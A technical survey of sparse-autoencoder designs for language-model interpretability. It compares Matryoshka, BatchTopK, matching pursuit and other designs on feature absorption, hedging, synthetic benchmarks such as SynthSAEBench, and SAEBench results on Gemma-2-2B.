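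The second test used a four-layer language model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The researchers trained ordinary autoencoders with 30 to 10,000 latents to see how concepts change as width grows. In the 300-latent autoencoder, a single latent fired on "she", "her", "girl" and female names. The corresponding latent in the 1,000-latent autoencoder failed to fire on many instances of "Lily" and "Sue", which had their own latents. A Matryoshka autoencoder with 25,000 latents had a general latent that did fire on these instances, as well as separate latents for Lily and Sue.

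This example was hand-picked, but Nabeshima also made a broader comparison. For each latent in a small autoencoder, Nabeshima found the latent in a large autoencoder whose firing correlated with it most closely. The average correlation was higher for Matryoshka autoencoders than for ordinary ones in most parts of the model, though not in the earliest layers. This shows that a large Matryoshka autoencoder retains what a small ordinary one learns. Whether those latents match the model's features depends on how good the small autoencoder was.

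### Results on Gemma-2-2B

The main experiment used the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The researchers trained five Matryoshka autoencoders on 500 million tokens each, with L0 values of 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320. They compared them with six other designs from the *SAEBench* collection, including BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU and Gated, which had the same training data in the same order. At an L0 of 40, the results were:

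| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |

The unexplained variance thus rises from 28% to 30%, or by about 7% of its original size, while absorption falls by 90%.

The language model's loss was less affected than reconstruction. When the researchers put the reconstructions back into Gemma-2-2B, its predictions were about as good with Matryoshka as with the other designs, especially at high L0. They suggest that Matryoshka latents may capture more of what the model uses. This is possible, but the same result would appear if the model were insensitive to the part of the activation that Matryoshka reconstructs worse. A similar loss is also weak evidence on whether single latents match single features.

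To look for shared components, the researchers measured the cosine similarity between each latent's decoder direction and its nearest neighbor's. The average was much lower for Matryoshka than for the other designs. They also trained meta-autoencoders on the decoder directions of autoencoders with 36,864 latents. With about four meta-latents per direction, the meta-autoencoders explained 55% of the variance in the directions for BatchTopK and 42% for Matryoshka. Both results fit the idea that later latents no longer contain copies of general ones. But as with the similarity penalty in *OrtSAE*, less sharing doesn't prove the latents are better.

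Matryoshka also had the best scores of all seven designs on the two concept-erasure tests, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. Its automated interpretability score was about the same as BatchTopK's. As width grew from about 4,000 to 16,000 to 65,000, Matryoshka's scores, averaged over three L0 values, improved or held steady on almost every measure. Other designs often got worse, which fits the earlier finding that absorption grows with width.

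Matryoshka showed no advantage on a model trained only on chess games, where researchers can check whether latents represent what is on the board. It did about as well as the other designs at an L0 up to 150 and slightly worse above that. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* notes that an L0 of 150 is hardly sparse for this model, whose activations have only 512 numbers. It also acknowledges that its other evaluations come mostly from one language model and that its absorption results rely on first letters.

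### Why the early probing results looked different

Bussmann's group had found no clear gain in k-sparse probing in December 2024, whereas the 2025 paper reports that Matryoshka beats BatchTopK at every L0 and beats all the designs at low L0. The two experiments differed in several ways:

| | December 2024 | 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Layer of Gemma-2-2B | 8 | 12 |
| Full width | 36,864 | 65,536 |
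| L0 | 32 | 20 to 320 |
| Matryoshka autoencoders | One, with each level tested separately | Five, with all latents in use |
| Compared with | BatchTopK autoencoders matched to each level | Six designs at full width |

No experiment has isolated which of these differences matters. In the early result, adding levels sometimes lowered the probing score, which is odd because a larger level contains every latent of the smaller ones. Bussmann's group suspected that the test wasn't picking the best latents. Testing levels separately also let BatchTopK benefit from narrow dictionaries, which have less absorption, whereas every BatchTopK autoencoder in the 2025 comparison was wide.

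Repeated runs support the later result. In the post that preceded *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues trained autoencoders with about 32,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, using five random seeds for each design and L0 values from 20 to 80. Matryoshka scored better than ordinary BatchTopK on probing with one latent, absorption, and targeted probe perturbation. The results for spurious correlation removal and automated interpretability were too noisy to show a clear trend.

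### The cost: hedging in the inner levels

The argument for Matryoshka autoencoders depends on the assumption that a small dictionary trained alone would learn clean general features. Chanin challenged this soon after the design appeared, arguing that an inner level is a narrow autoencoder, so its general latents should mix in some of the specific features, as in the one-latent experiments on hedging.

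For a general feature and one specific feature, Chanin and colleagues worked out the mixture exactly. They assumed a single latent with encoder weights equal to its decoder direction, and no constant offset. If $\theta$ is the angle between the latent's direction and the general feature's, their result is equivalent to

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2\,p_{gs}}{p_g}$$

where $p_g$ is the share of tokens with only the general feature and $p_{gs}$ the share with both. In the "short" example these are 8% and 2%, which gives an angle of about 13 degrees. The latent's direction then contains nearly a quarter as much of $s$ as of $g$. The angle is zero only if the specific feature never occurs.

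The same mixing appeared when they trained a Matryoshka autoencoder on 20 artificial features, three of which were parents with three children each. The levels had 3, 12 and 20 latents, so the first level had exactly enough latents for the parents. Each of these latents represented a parent plus a little of all three of its children. Each child's latent also contained small negative amounts of the other two children, which cancel what the parent's latent adds by mistake. For example, if the latent for "starts with S" contains some of "short" and some of "sun", then on the word "short" another latent has to remove the "sun".

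Chanin and colleagues therefore conclude in *Feature Hedging* that Matryoshka autoencoders reduce absorption but increase hedging. A general latent no longer misses whole groups of cases, but its direction now includes some of other features' directions. This is probably a good tradeoff for detecting a concept, because a latent whose direction includes a little of "short" still fires on every S word. It is less clearly good for editing the model, because strengthening the latent would also push the activation toward "short".

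Chanin also concluded that the design shouldn't be expected to eliminate absorption, because the inner latents never match the general features exactly. The remaining rate of 0.05 on Gemma-2-2B is consistent with this, although pairs of latents within the same level could also account for it. *Broken Latents* reports that another remedy, making the encoder weights equal to the decoder directions, seemed to solve absorption in toy models but failed when the autoencoder had fewer latents than there were true features.

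### Balancing the two faults

Absorption and hedging change a general latent's encoder in opposite ways. Absorption makes the latent fire less when a specific feature is present, and hedging makes it fire more. Chanin and colleagues try to make the two cancel by giving each level's error its own weight $\beta_j$:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \beta_j\,\lVert x - \hat{x}_j \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

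This version of the loss is for BatchTopK. Designs with a sparsity penalty add it to each level's error before weighting. The result is a standard Matryoshka autoencoder if every weight is 1, and an ordinary sparse autoencoder if only the last level has a weight above zero.

The "short" example shows what the weight does. Give the inner level a weight of $\beta$ and the full autoencoder a weight of 1. Absorption now adds $0.02\beta$ to the error, so with a penalty of $\lambda$ for each firing it pays whenever $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$. For hedging, suppose the general latent adds $g + cs$ every time it fires, and the specific latent supplies whatever is missing on "short". The inner error is lowest at $c = 0.2$ and the full-size error at $c = 0$. Their weighted sum is lowest at

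$$c = \frac{\beta}{5\beta + 4}$$

| Inner weight $\beta$ | Absorption pays if $\lambda$ is above | Amount of "short" in the general latent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Very large | Never | 0.20 |

A higher weight protects against absorption but increases hedging.

Chanin and colleagues tested this on four artificial features. The general feature was present on 25% of inputs, and each of three specific features on 15% of those. The inner level had one latent, for the general feature. They started training from the correct solution to see whether the latents would move away from it at each weight. With no inner weight, the inner latent developed gaps. With an effectively infinite weight, where it learned only from the inner level's error, it took in some of all three specific features. At a weight of 0.25, it was almost correct.

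The balance was easy to find because the three specific features were equally common. In a second version, they appeared in 2%, 20% and 50% of the inputs with the general feature. The best weight was then about 0.17, but the general latent still took in some of the most common specific feature and missed part of the rarest. Hedging is stronger for common specific features, so a single weight can't suit all of them. Chanin and colleagues suggest learning a separate weight for each latent, but they haven't tried it.

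They also trained reweighted autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 40 and levels of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents. The largest level had a weight of 1, and each smaller level's weight was a fixed multiple of the next larger level's. With a multiplier of 0.75, the smallest level had a weight of about 0.32. Over ten random seeds per setting, autoencoders with multipliers around 0.75 did better than both a standard Matryoshka and an ordinary autoencoder on targeted probe perturbation, feature splitting and sparse probing, and absorption remained low. Unlike targeted probe perturbation, spurious correlation removal kept improving at higher multipliers. The researchers couldn't explain the difference, since the two tests are supposed to measure the same thing.

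*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* tests two variants that support this. The first weights each level in proportion to the number of latents it adds, which gives the small levels less influence. Gemma-2-2B's loss with the reconstructions fell to about the level of BatchTopK, but absorption and spurious correlation removal got worse. The second stops the errors of larger levels from changing the latents of smaller ones, which applies the toy example's infinite weight to a real model. Absorption improved at low L0, but the language model's loss, sparse probing and spurious correlation removal all got worse, which could happen if the inner latents hedged more.

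Another proposed remedy changes the squared error. Squaring penalizes one large error more than several small ones, which is why mixing part of an unrepresented feature into a latent can lower the loss. Chanin and colleagues trained with the squared error, then switched to its square root, which they call snap loss. In the toy Matryoshka autoencoder with 20 features, this removed nearly all the mixing. On Gemma-2-2B, it made no visible difference to reconstruction or to any of the *SAEBench* measures they tried. Snap loss failed in their toy models when features were strongly correlated, so they infer that hedging in real autoencoders is either too strong for it to fix or too weak for the tests to detect.

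### How much of the reconstruction gap is a real loss?

Some loss of fidelity is unavoidable. An ordinary autoencoder trains only on the full-size error, while a Matryoshka autoencoder also trains on several others. If both train perfectly, the Matryoshka autoencoder can't have a lower full-size error than the ordinary one.

Part of the gap arises because a Matryoshka autoencoder uses firings on general features that a BatchTopK autoencoder avoids through absorption. At a fixed L0, these extra firings leave fewer for other features, so some go unrepresented. The first-letter results give a rough idea of the scale. If BatchTopK absorbs the letter on 49% of the tested words and Matryoshka on 5%, Matryoshka uses about 0.44 more firings per word on first letters, or about 1% of an L0 of 40. Other general features, such as parts of speech or topics, would add to this. A dictionary of the model's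 true features would also need these extra firings, so this part of the gap isn't a flaw in the Matryoshka design.

The remaining part is a real loss with two likely sources. The first is hedging. At equal weights, the general latent in the "short" example contains 0.11 of the specific feature, which adds an error of about 0.012 on every S word except "short". Allowing more firings removes this error only if the autoencoder uses one of them to cancel it. The second source is the way the levels share the firing limit. In a Matryoshka autoencoder with 36,864 latents and an L0 of 32, the first 2,304 latents accounted for 22 of the 32 firings. Those latents reduce the error in all five levels, so training can favor them over later latents that would improve the full reconstruction more. Separate limits for each level might reduce this loss, but the researchers haven't tested them.

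The best evidence that the real loss can be large comes from varying the number of levels. Using three levels instead of five improved the language model's loss but worsened absorption, so the improvement could come only from the return of a shortcut. Using ten levels instead of five made the language model's loss and the interpretability of the latents much worse but reduced absorption only slightly, so most of the added damage can't be a result of reducing absorption. More hedging is a plausible cause, because the smallest level had only 384 latents instead of 2,048.

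Nobody has measured how much of the two-percentage-point gap in explained variance with five levels is a real loss, and how much arises because BatchTopK saves firings through absorption and merging. Researchers could estimate this by counting the firings BatchTopK saves in these ways across many kinds of concepts, then allowing a Matryoshka autoencoder that many more. The remaining gap would be the real loss. At high L0, the language model predicts about equally well with either autoencoder, so the real loss probably has little effect on the model's predictions. It could have more effect at low L0, where the predictions are less clearly equal in quality.

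## Does better reconstruction mean better features when the true features are known?

Better reconstruction does not reliably mean better features. Researchers can test this by building synthetic activations from features they choose, then comparing each latent with those features. In the largest such test, Matryoshka autoencoders learned the best latents of five designs but reconstructed poorly. The design that reconstructed best, matching pursuit, learned poor latents. A second study found much lower success and a different ranking, largely because it used different data and measures. Both studies used thousands of features, whereas the toy models in which training moved away from a correct dictionary had at most 50.

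### Building activations from known features

The standard synthetic model of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, SynthSAEBench-16k, has 16,384 features in a space of 768 dimensions. It produces each activation in four steps:

1. Draw which features are present. The most common has a probability of 40% and the rarest 0.05%, and many are weakly correlated.
2. Apply a hierarchy. Two-thirds of the features belong to 128 trees, in which each feature above the bottom level has four children. A child can be present only if its parent is, and two children of the same parent can't be present together, just as an animal can't be both a dog and a bird.
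3. Draw a strength for each feature that is present, typically between 4 and 5. A child is stronger when its parent is stronger.
4. Multiply each feature's direction by its strength and add up the results, along with a constant offset.

An activation contains 34 features on average, which is the true L0. The feature directions are random, apart from a short adjustment that reduces their overlap. A typical feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbor. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B would have the same nearest-neighbor similarity.

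The standard autoencoder for this data has 4,096 latents, one for every four features, to imitate the shortage of latents on real models. Training one takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single GPU, so the researchers could train five copies of every design at every L0.

### Separate scores for direction and firing

The first quality measure is the mean correlation coefficient, or MCC, which scores decoder directions. A program pairs each latent with a different true feature, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity, and then averages:

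$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{4096} \sum_{(i,j)} \big|\cos(d_i, f_j)\big|$$

Here $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, and $f_j$ is the direction of the feature paired with it. Random decoder directions would score roughly 0.15, since that is about how close any direction comes to the nearest of 16,384 features.

The highest possible MCC is 1, but an autoencoder this narrow is unlikely to reach it by minimizing squared error. The post *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* describes training a decoder of width 4,096 on the true strengths of the features, as if the encoder were perfect. The decoder's MCC was about 0.87. Hedging probably explains the shortfall, since 12,288 features have no latent.

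The second measure scores firing. It combines each latent's precision $P$ and recall $R$ on its best-matching feature into an F1 score

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

and averages over all latents. An absorbed latent with exactly the right direction, a precision of 100% and a recall of 80% would have an F1 of 0.89. A hedged latent can have the opposite problem, firing at the right times with a direction that is slightly wrong.

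### How five designs ranked

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and matching pursuit autoencoders at L0 values from 15 to 45. Matryoshka had the best MCC and F1, which peaked at about 0.78 and 0.88 respectively, despite poor variance explained. Matching pursuit explained the most variance but had poor MCC and F1. JumpReLU and BatchTopK were about equal in both reconstruction and feature quality, as they usually are on language models.

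Matryoshka's scores dropped at the lowest L0 values, where many of its latents were dead or fired extremely rarely. The usual auxiliary loss is based on the full autoencoder's error. This is a poor target for dead latents in the first level, which has only 128 latents and a much larger reconstruction error. When the researchers gave each level its own auxiliary loss, fewer latents died and the scores improved, especially at low L0. This supports their view that the drop is a training problem and not a basic weakness of the design, but it doesn't settle the question because some latents still died.

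The ranking mostly held when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the strength and pattern of the correlations, how often features occurred, how much their strengths varied, and the depth of the hierarchy. Stronger correlations generally raised variance explained and slightly lowered F1, as one would expect if autoencoders mix correlated features. The main exception was that the old ReLU design with its L1 penalty had the best MCC when each feature's strength varied widely, and the researchers don't know why.

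No design detected features as well as supervised linear probes trained with logistic regression, which reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. A weighted sum and a threshold are therefore enough to detect these features almost perfectly, and an ordinary encoder computes the same kind of function. The probes had the advantage of training on labels, and the researchers tuned a threshold for each one. However, *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* reports that a modified Matryoshka autoencoder later reached 0.97 on this data, so an autoencoder can do about as well without labels.

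### Matching pursuit: choosing latents one at a time

An ordinary encoder computes all its latents at once. Matching pursuit, an algorithm that Mallat and Zhang published in 1993, chooses them in sequence, and Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, built it into a sparse autoencoder. There is no separate encoder. To describe an activation with $k$ picks, the autoencoder does the following:

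1. Set the remainder $r$ equal to the activation.
2. Find the latent whose decoder direction $d$ has the largest dot product with $r$.
3. Add $d \cdot r$ to that latent's value, and subtract $(d \cdot r)\,d$ from $r$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been $k$ picks.

If $d$ has length 1, each pick lowers the squared error by $(d \cdot r)^2$. The remainder is at right angles to $d$, so the next pick has to capture something else.

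This helps when directions overlap. Suppose an activation contains feature A at strength 4 and feature B at strength 1, with A and B at right angles. Feature C is absent, but its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with A and 0.6 with B. The dot products are:

| | A (present) | B (present) | C (absent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the whole activation | 4 | 1 | 3.8 |
| With the remainder after removing A | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |

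If a TopK encoder used these directions as its weights and could choose two latents, it would choose A and C. Matching pursuit chooses A, subtracts A's contribution from the input, and then correctly chooses B.

Matching pursuit SAEs are slower to run because each pick needs about as much compute as an ordinary encoder uses for the whole activation. Chanin's post *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* (2025) reports that training on Gemma-2-2B could take over 100 hours without a limit on the number of picks, compared with about 2 hours for an ordinary SAE.

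Costa and colleagues found that matching pursuit autoencoders had a better tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction than existing designs on four vision models. They also compared designs on 20 artificial features arranged in a two-level tree. ReLU and BatchTopK autoencoders showed absorption. Matryoshka autoencoders avoided it but introduced negative overlaps between sibling features. Only matching pursuit recovered the true similarities within and between levels, as long as siblings didn't overlap too much.

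### How matching pursuit exploits accidental overlap

The results on SynthSAEBench-16k are much less favorable, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ran an experiment to find out why. They kept the 16,384 features but varied the number of dimensions, originally 768, between 256 and 1,536. With fewer dimensions, the feature directions have to overlap more. They trained every design at an L0 of 25.

As overlap increased, variance explained fell for the other designs but rose for matching pursuit. The matching pursuit autoencoder's MCC and F1 fell, so its features got worse even as its reconstruction improved.

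A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the remainder is pure noise, unrelated to any latent. The closest of 4,096 random directions will still point slightly the same way, so picking it removes a little under 1% of the remainder's squared length in 1,536 dimensions and about 5% in 256 dimensions. Matching pursuit always finds the closest direction and gives it the best value for the current remainder, so even a false firing lowers the error. In an ordinary autoencoder, a false firing often raises the error because the encoder sets the latent's value without accounting for what the other latents already reconstruct.

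The follow-up post on SynthSAEBench describes a similar problem with another encoder, which refines its first estimate of the latents in several passes. With more than three passes, the SAE explained more variance, but its latents no longer matched the true features well.

Tests on Gemma-2-2B gave similar results. Chanin's post compares matching pursuit with BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders of the same width, about 32,000 latents, at L0 values of about 85 and 265. Matching pursuit explained the most variance at both L0 values. But it did notably worse than the other two designs on sparse probing, with either one latent or 16, and had much more absorption. Chanin cautions that the analysis was not rigorous, and it involved only a few autoencoders.

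The extra absorption makes sense given how matching pursuit picks latents. Take the activation $g + s$ for the word "short", where $g$ is "starts with S" and $s$ is the word itself. If a latent has the direction $(g + s)/\sqrt{2}$, its dot product with the activation is 1.41, compared with 1 for the general latent, whose direction is $g$. Matching pursuit picks the latent with the larger dot product first, which leaves no residual, so the general latent doesn't fire. This happens without the special weights that an ordinary encoder has to learn to keep the general latent off.

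It is unclear why the same problem didn't appear in Costa and colleagues' tree. This may be because they placed parents and children at exact right angles, which suits the algorithm, and used few enough features that accidental overlap hardly mattered. They presented matching pursuit as a way to study hierarchical features, not as a superior design, and warned that it might work poorly on other kinds of features.

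### A harder synthetic test

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activations from 3,200 independent features with random directions in 100 dimensions. Each activation contained 20 of these features on average. They trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so both settings matched the data. To measure recovery, they found the latent most similar to each true feature.

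In the first version of the data, every feature was equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with cosine similarity above 0.8.

In the second version, some features were far more common than others, as in real models. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

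Dictionaries with only 7% to 9% of the true features could explain 71% of the variance if those features were the most frequent ones. They would then make up between 50% and 60% of all feature occurrences in the data, so a good reconstruction wouldn't depend much on the rest. TopK recovered almost half of the true features, which on the same assumption would make up nearly 99% of occurrences. Yet it explained about as much variance as the dictionaries with less than a tenth of the true features, so variance explained didn't distinguish between them.

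Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because its strict limit on every activation leaves less room for alternative solutions. But BatchTopK differs from TopK mainly in sharing that limit across a batch, and it would be surprising if this alone reduced recovery from nearly all the features to three. Training may have gone wrong for the other designs.

### Why the two studies look so different

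An MCC of 0.78 and a recovery rate of 7% sound contradictory, but the studies used different data and counted different things:

| | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | Korznikov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Features and dimensions | 16,384 in 768 | 3,200 in 100 |
| Features per activation | 34 | 20 |
| Similarity to the nearest feature | 0.15 | About 0.36 |
| Relations between features | Hierarchy and correlation | None |
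| Rarest feature | 1 activation in 2,000 | 1 in about 316,000 |
| Latents | 4,096 | 3,200 |
| Score | Average similarity of matched pairs | Share of all features recovered |

Much of the difference comes from the measures themselves. MCC averages over the 4,096 matched latents and leaves out the unmatched features. The recovery rate counts every feature, so no autoencoder with 4,096 latents could score above 25% on SynthSAEBench-16k, however good its latents were.

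Korznikov and colleagues' features are also much harder to tell apart than those in SynthSAEBench-16k. If an encoder's directions match the true features exactly and every feature has strength 1 when present, the other features on the token add noise to each pre-activation with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{20/100} = 0.45$. About 40 absent features would then typically have pre-activations above 1, twice the number of features present. In SynthSAEBench-16k the noise is about $\sqrt{34/768} = 0.21$, and almost no absent feature would exceed 1. About half of the features in the second version of Korznikov and colleagues' data are also rarer than the rarest one in SynthSAEBench-16k, so the autoencoder has fewer examples of them to learn from.

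The lack of a hierarchy matters particularly for Matryoshka because its nested levels have no general features to protect when all features are independent. Its lead on SynthSAEBench-16k therefore supports using it on hierarchical data, but not on all data.

These differences don't explain everything. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench, measuring the average similarity between each true feature and its closest latent:

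| Design | Variance explained, $k = 20$ | Similarity, $k = 20$ | Variance explained, $k = 100$ | Similarity, $k = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

Matryoshka comes last here, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found it best. The designs also rank in almost the same order on reconstruction and feature recovery, so in this test, designs with better reconstruction generally had better features.

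Training choices probably explain part of the conflict. Korznikov and colleagues kept the settings from their own synthetic data, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adjusted JumpReLU and Matryoshka for the benchmark. The widths probably differed too. A latent can't have a similarity of 0.8 with two features that are nearly at right angles, so an average similarity of 0.825 over all 16,384 features would require far more than 4,096 latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't include ordinary TopK among their five designs, so nobody has compared it with a well-tuned Matryoshka autoencoder on this data.

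### Random baselines on language models

Korznikov and colleagues then asked whether the usual tests on language models would notice if an autoencoder had failed to learn features. They trained three kinds of autoencoder with a part that was random:

- In the frozen decoder, the decoder directions stay at their random starting values.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, they can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
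- In the frozen encoder, the encoder weights stay random, and training sets only the thresholds and the decoder.

For BatchTopK autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, the average scores over three seeds were:

| | Variance explained | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
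| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, and the fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90. Even with a frozen encoder, about 30% of latents scored above 0.7, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that their baselines "match" fully trained autoencoders is too strong. Their headline comparison uses the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline matches full training on all of them. Across the two language models and three layers they studied, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on probing with one latent and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. Some of the ties on RAVEL are also weak evidence of a match, because an edit that changes nothing scores about 0.5, and at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B even the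 fully trained autoencoders scored only 0.51.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests, because a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with almost any other direction. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so these latents can move a long way toward real features.

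Both decoder baselines also train the encoder freely, and the encoder determines when each latent fires. Probing and automated interpretability depend on firing and hardly at all on decoder directions, so a sparse autoencoder can score well on them even if its decoder directions are completely wrong. The frozen encoder gives a stronger reason to distrust these scores, because a random pattern of firing still scores well above chance. With 73,728 latents, some will match a labeled concept by luck.

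### What synthetic data assumes

Both synthetic studies assume that every feature is a single direction and that an activation is the sum of the features present. Language models may not always work this way. Costa and colleagues cite evidence that some concepts, such as the days of the week, take up several dimensions, and that some features can't be detected with a weighted sum.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that this makes their benchmark a minimum standard, since a design that fails when the assumption is true by construction is very unlikely to work on a real model. The argument is better for rejecting designs than for ranking them, because two designs that both do well on linear features might differ greatly on other kinds. Chanin later used the same data to audit *SAEBench*, but could not use it for automated interpretability or RAVEL because the features in the data have no meaning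 in words.

The researchers also had to guess how many features there are, how often they occur and how they relate to one another. In SynthSAEBench-16k, a feature's direction is unrelated to its place in the hierarchy, whereas related concepts in a language model may have related directions. Matching pursuit was designed to use such structure, so the benchmark may put it at a disadvantage. But matching pursuit also had poor probing and absorption scores on Gemma-2-2B, which suggests that its problems aren't just a product of the synthetic data.

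## Do the designs that reconstruct best also do best on other tests?

Better reconstruction only partly goes with better scores on other tests. The original ReLU design reconstructs worst and also comes last on four other tests in *SAEBench*, so the newer designs' gains in reconstruction did not generally come with lower quality. Among the newer designs, though, reconstruction does not predict other scores well. At low L0, Matryoshka autoencoders reconstruct less well than four other designs but lead on five of the benchmark's eight measures. Chanin's 2026 audit of the benchmark weakens that result, because two of those five measures failed its checks and another was not covered.

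### The order on each test

Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 autoencoders for the benchmark, covering seven designs and widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000. They used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, and layer 8 of Pythia-160M. The designs are ReLU, Gated, TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, a Matryoshka version of BatchTopK, and p-anneal, a ReLU autoencoder whose penalty begins as L1 and gradually shifts toward a count of active latents.

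Besides loss recovered and the six tests of feature quality, the benchmark measures unlearning, the removal of a model's knowledge of dangerous biology. The tester picks latents that fire often on biology papers but rarely on Wikipedia, and sets them to negative values whenever they fire. The score is how far the model's accuracy on biology questions falls while its accuracy on unrelated subjects stays above 99%.

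At an L0 below 100, the designs on the frontier ranked, from best to worst, BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-anneal and ReLU. At an L0 between 100 and 500, the first five were nearly equal, while p-anneal and ReLU still trailed.

The next table shows which designs came first and last on the other tests, for the widest autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of about 40 to 200. The last two columns give scores that Zhu and colleagues measured on the same layer in separate runs. Higher scores are better except for absorption.

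| Test | First | Last | TopK | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption | Matryoshka | ReLU | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| RAVEL | Matryoshka | ReLU | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Matryoshka | ReLU | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Matryoshka | ReLU | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Sparse probing | Matryoshka, or close to it | No clear order | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Unlearning | No clear order | No clear order | 0.88 | 0.90 |
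| Automated interpretability | Matryoshka and BatchTopK about level | No clear order | – | – |

Matryoshka's lead over other designs was clearest on absorption and SCR, where Karvonen and colleagues reported a margin of 30% to 40%. The gap on absorption can be much larger. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* reports absorption rates of 0.05 for Matryoshka and 0.49 for BatchTopK.

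The other newer designs are hard to tell apart. TopK and JumpReLU, second and third on the frontier, differed by no more than 0.02 on any test in Zhu and colleagues' runs at layer 12. At layer 14, their order reversed on both RAVEL and absorption. The differences that do appear don't always match the frontier ranking. Gated autoencoders recover more of the language model's loss than p-anneal ones, but p-anneal consistently has less absorption.

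### ReLU and the cost of better reconstruction

If designers had improved the frontier between sparsity and reconstruction by sacrificing feature quality, the ReLU design should have kept an advantage on the quality tests. It seemed to for a few months after Karvonen and colleagues first released the benchmark in December 2024. Their ReLU autoencoders had less absorption than their TopK and JumpReLU ones, and they concluded that pursuing a better frontier had made absorption significantly worse.

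They reversed this finding in March 2025. After they switched to a better way of training ReLU autoencoders, that design had the most absorption of all seven. They think the earlier ReLU autoencoders did well because so many of their latents were dead. This makes sense, because a dictionary with few working latents, like a narrow dictionary, has few specific latents to take over from the general ones.

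Single-latent probing tests whether one latent can capture a concept. ReLU autoencoders with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200 scored highest on it, even though ReLU had the worst tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction. The high L0 may explain this better than the design does, since absorption falls as L0 rises and a probe can set its own threshold for a latent that fires too often.

### Where Matryoshka's lead disappears

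Matryoshka often lost its lead once L0 rose above 200. Karvonen and colleagues note that people usually choose a lower L0, but RAVEL and TPP scores tended to be highest above 400. They suspect that a low L0 forces several concepts into each latent, which would fit the earlier evidence on merging and hedging. Automated interpretability was often better at low L0, and they recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise.

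Matryoshka's lead was clearest at 65,000 latents, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that it may shrink or vanish in smaller dictionaries. As dictionaries grew wider, reconstruction and automated interpretability improved for every design. Absorption worsened less for Matryoshka than for the other designs, and its SCR score generally improved while most others' fell.

Most designs had lower SCR scores at 65,000 latents than at 16,000, even when the researchers varied the number of latents zeroed from 5 to 500. The fall therefore doesn't seem to result only from zeroing a fixed number of latents, which is a smaller share of a wider dictionary. ReLU was an exception because its score rose with width, but it started lower than any other design's, so improvement with width doesn't by itself show that a design is good.

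On Pythia-160M, Matryoshka had no advantage in SCR. As with absorption, the reason may be that the small model hasn't learned the labeled concepts well. Even so, Gemma-2-2B is the only language model in the benchmark on which all the designs were compared and Matryoshka showed all its advantages.

### Two tests from outside the benchmark

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, scored the interpretability of latents from more than 600 autoencoders, including those of *SAEBench*. As in other automated tests, a judge is given a written explanation of each latent, but here it uses the explanation to rank three passages by how strongly the latent fires on them. The passages come from the low, middle and high parts of the latent's activation range. The score is the share of rankings that are entirely correct, which would be one in six for random guessing.

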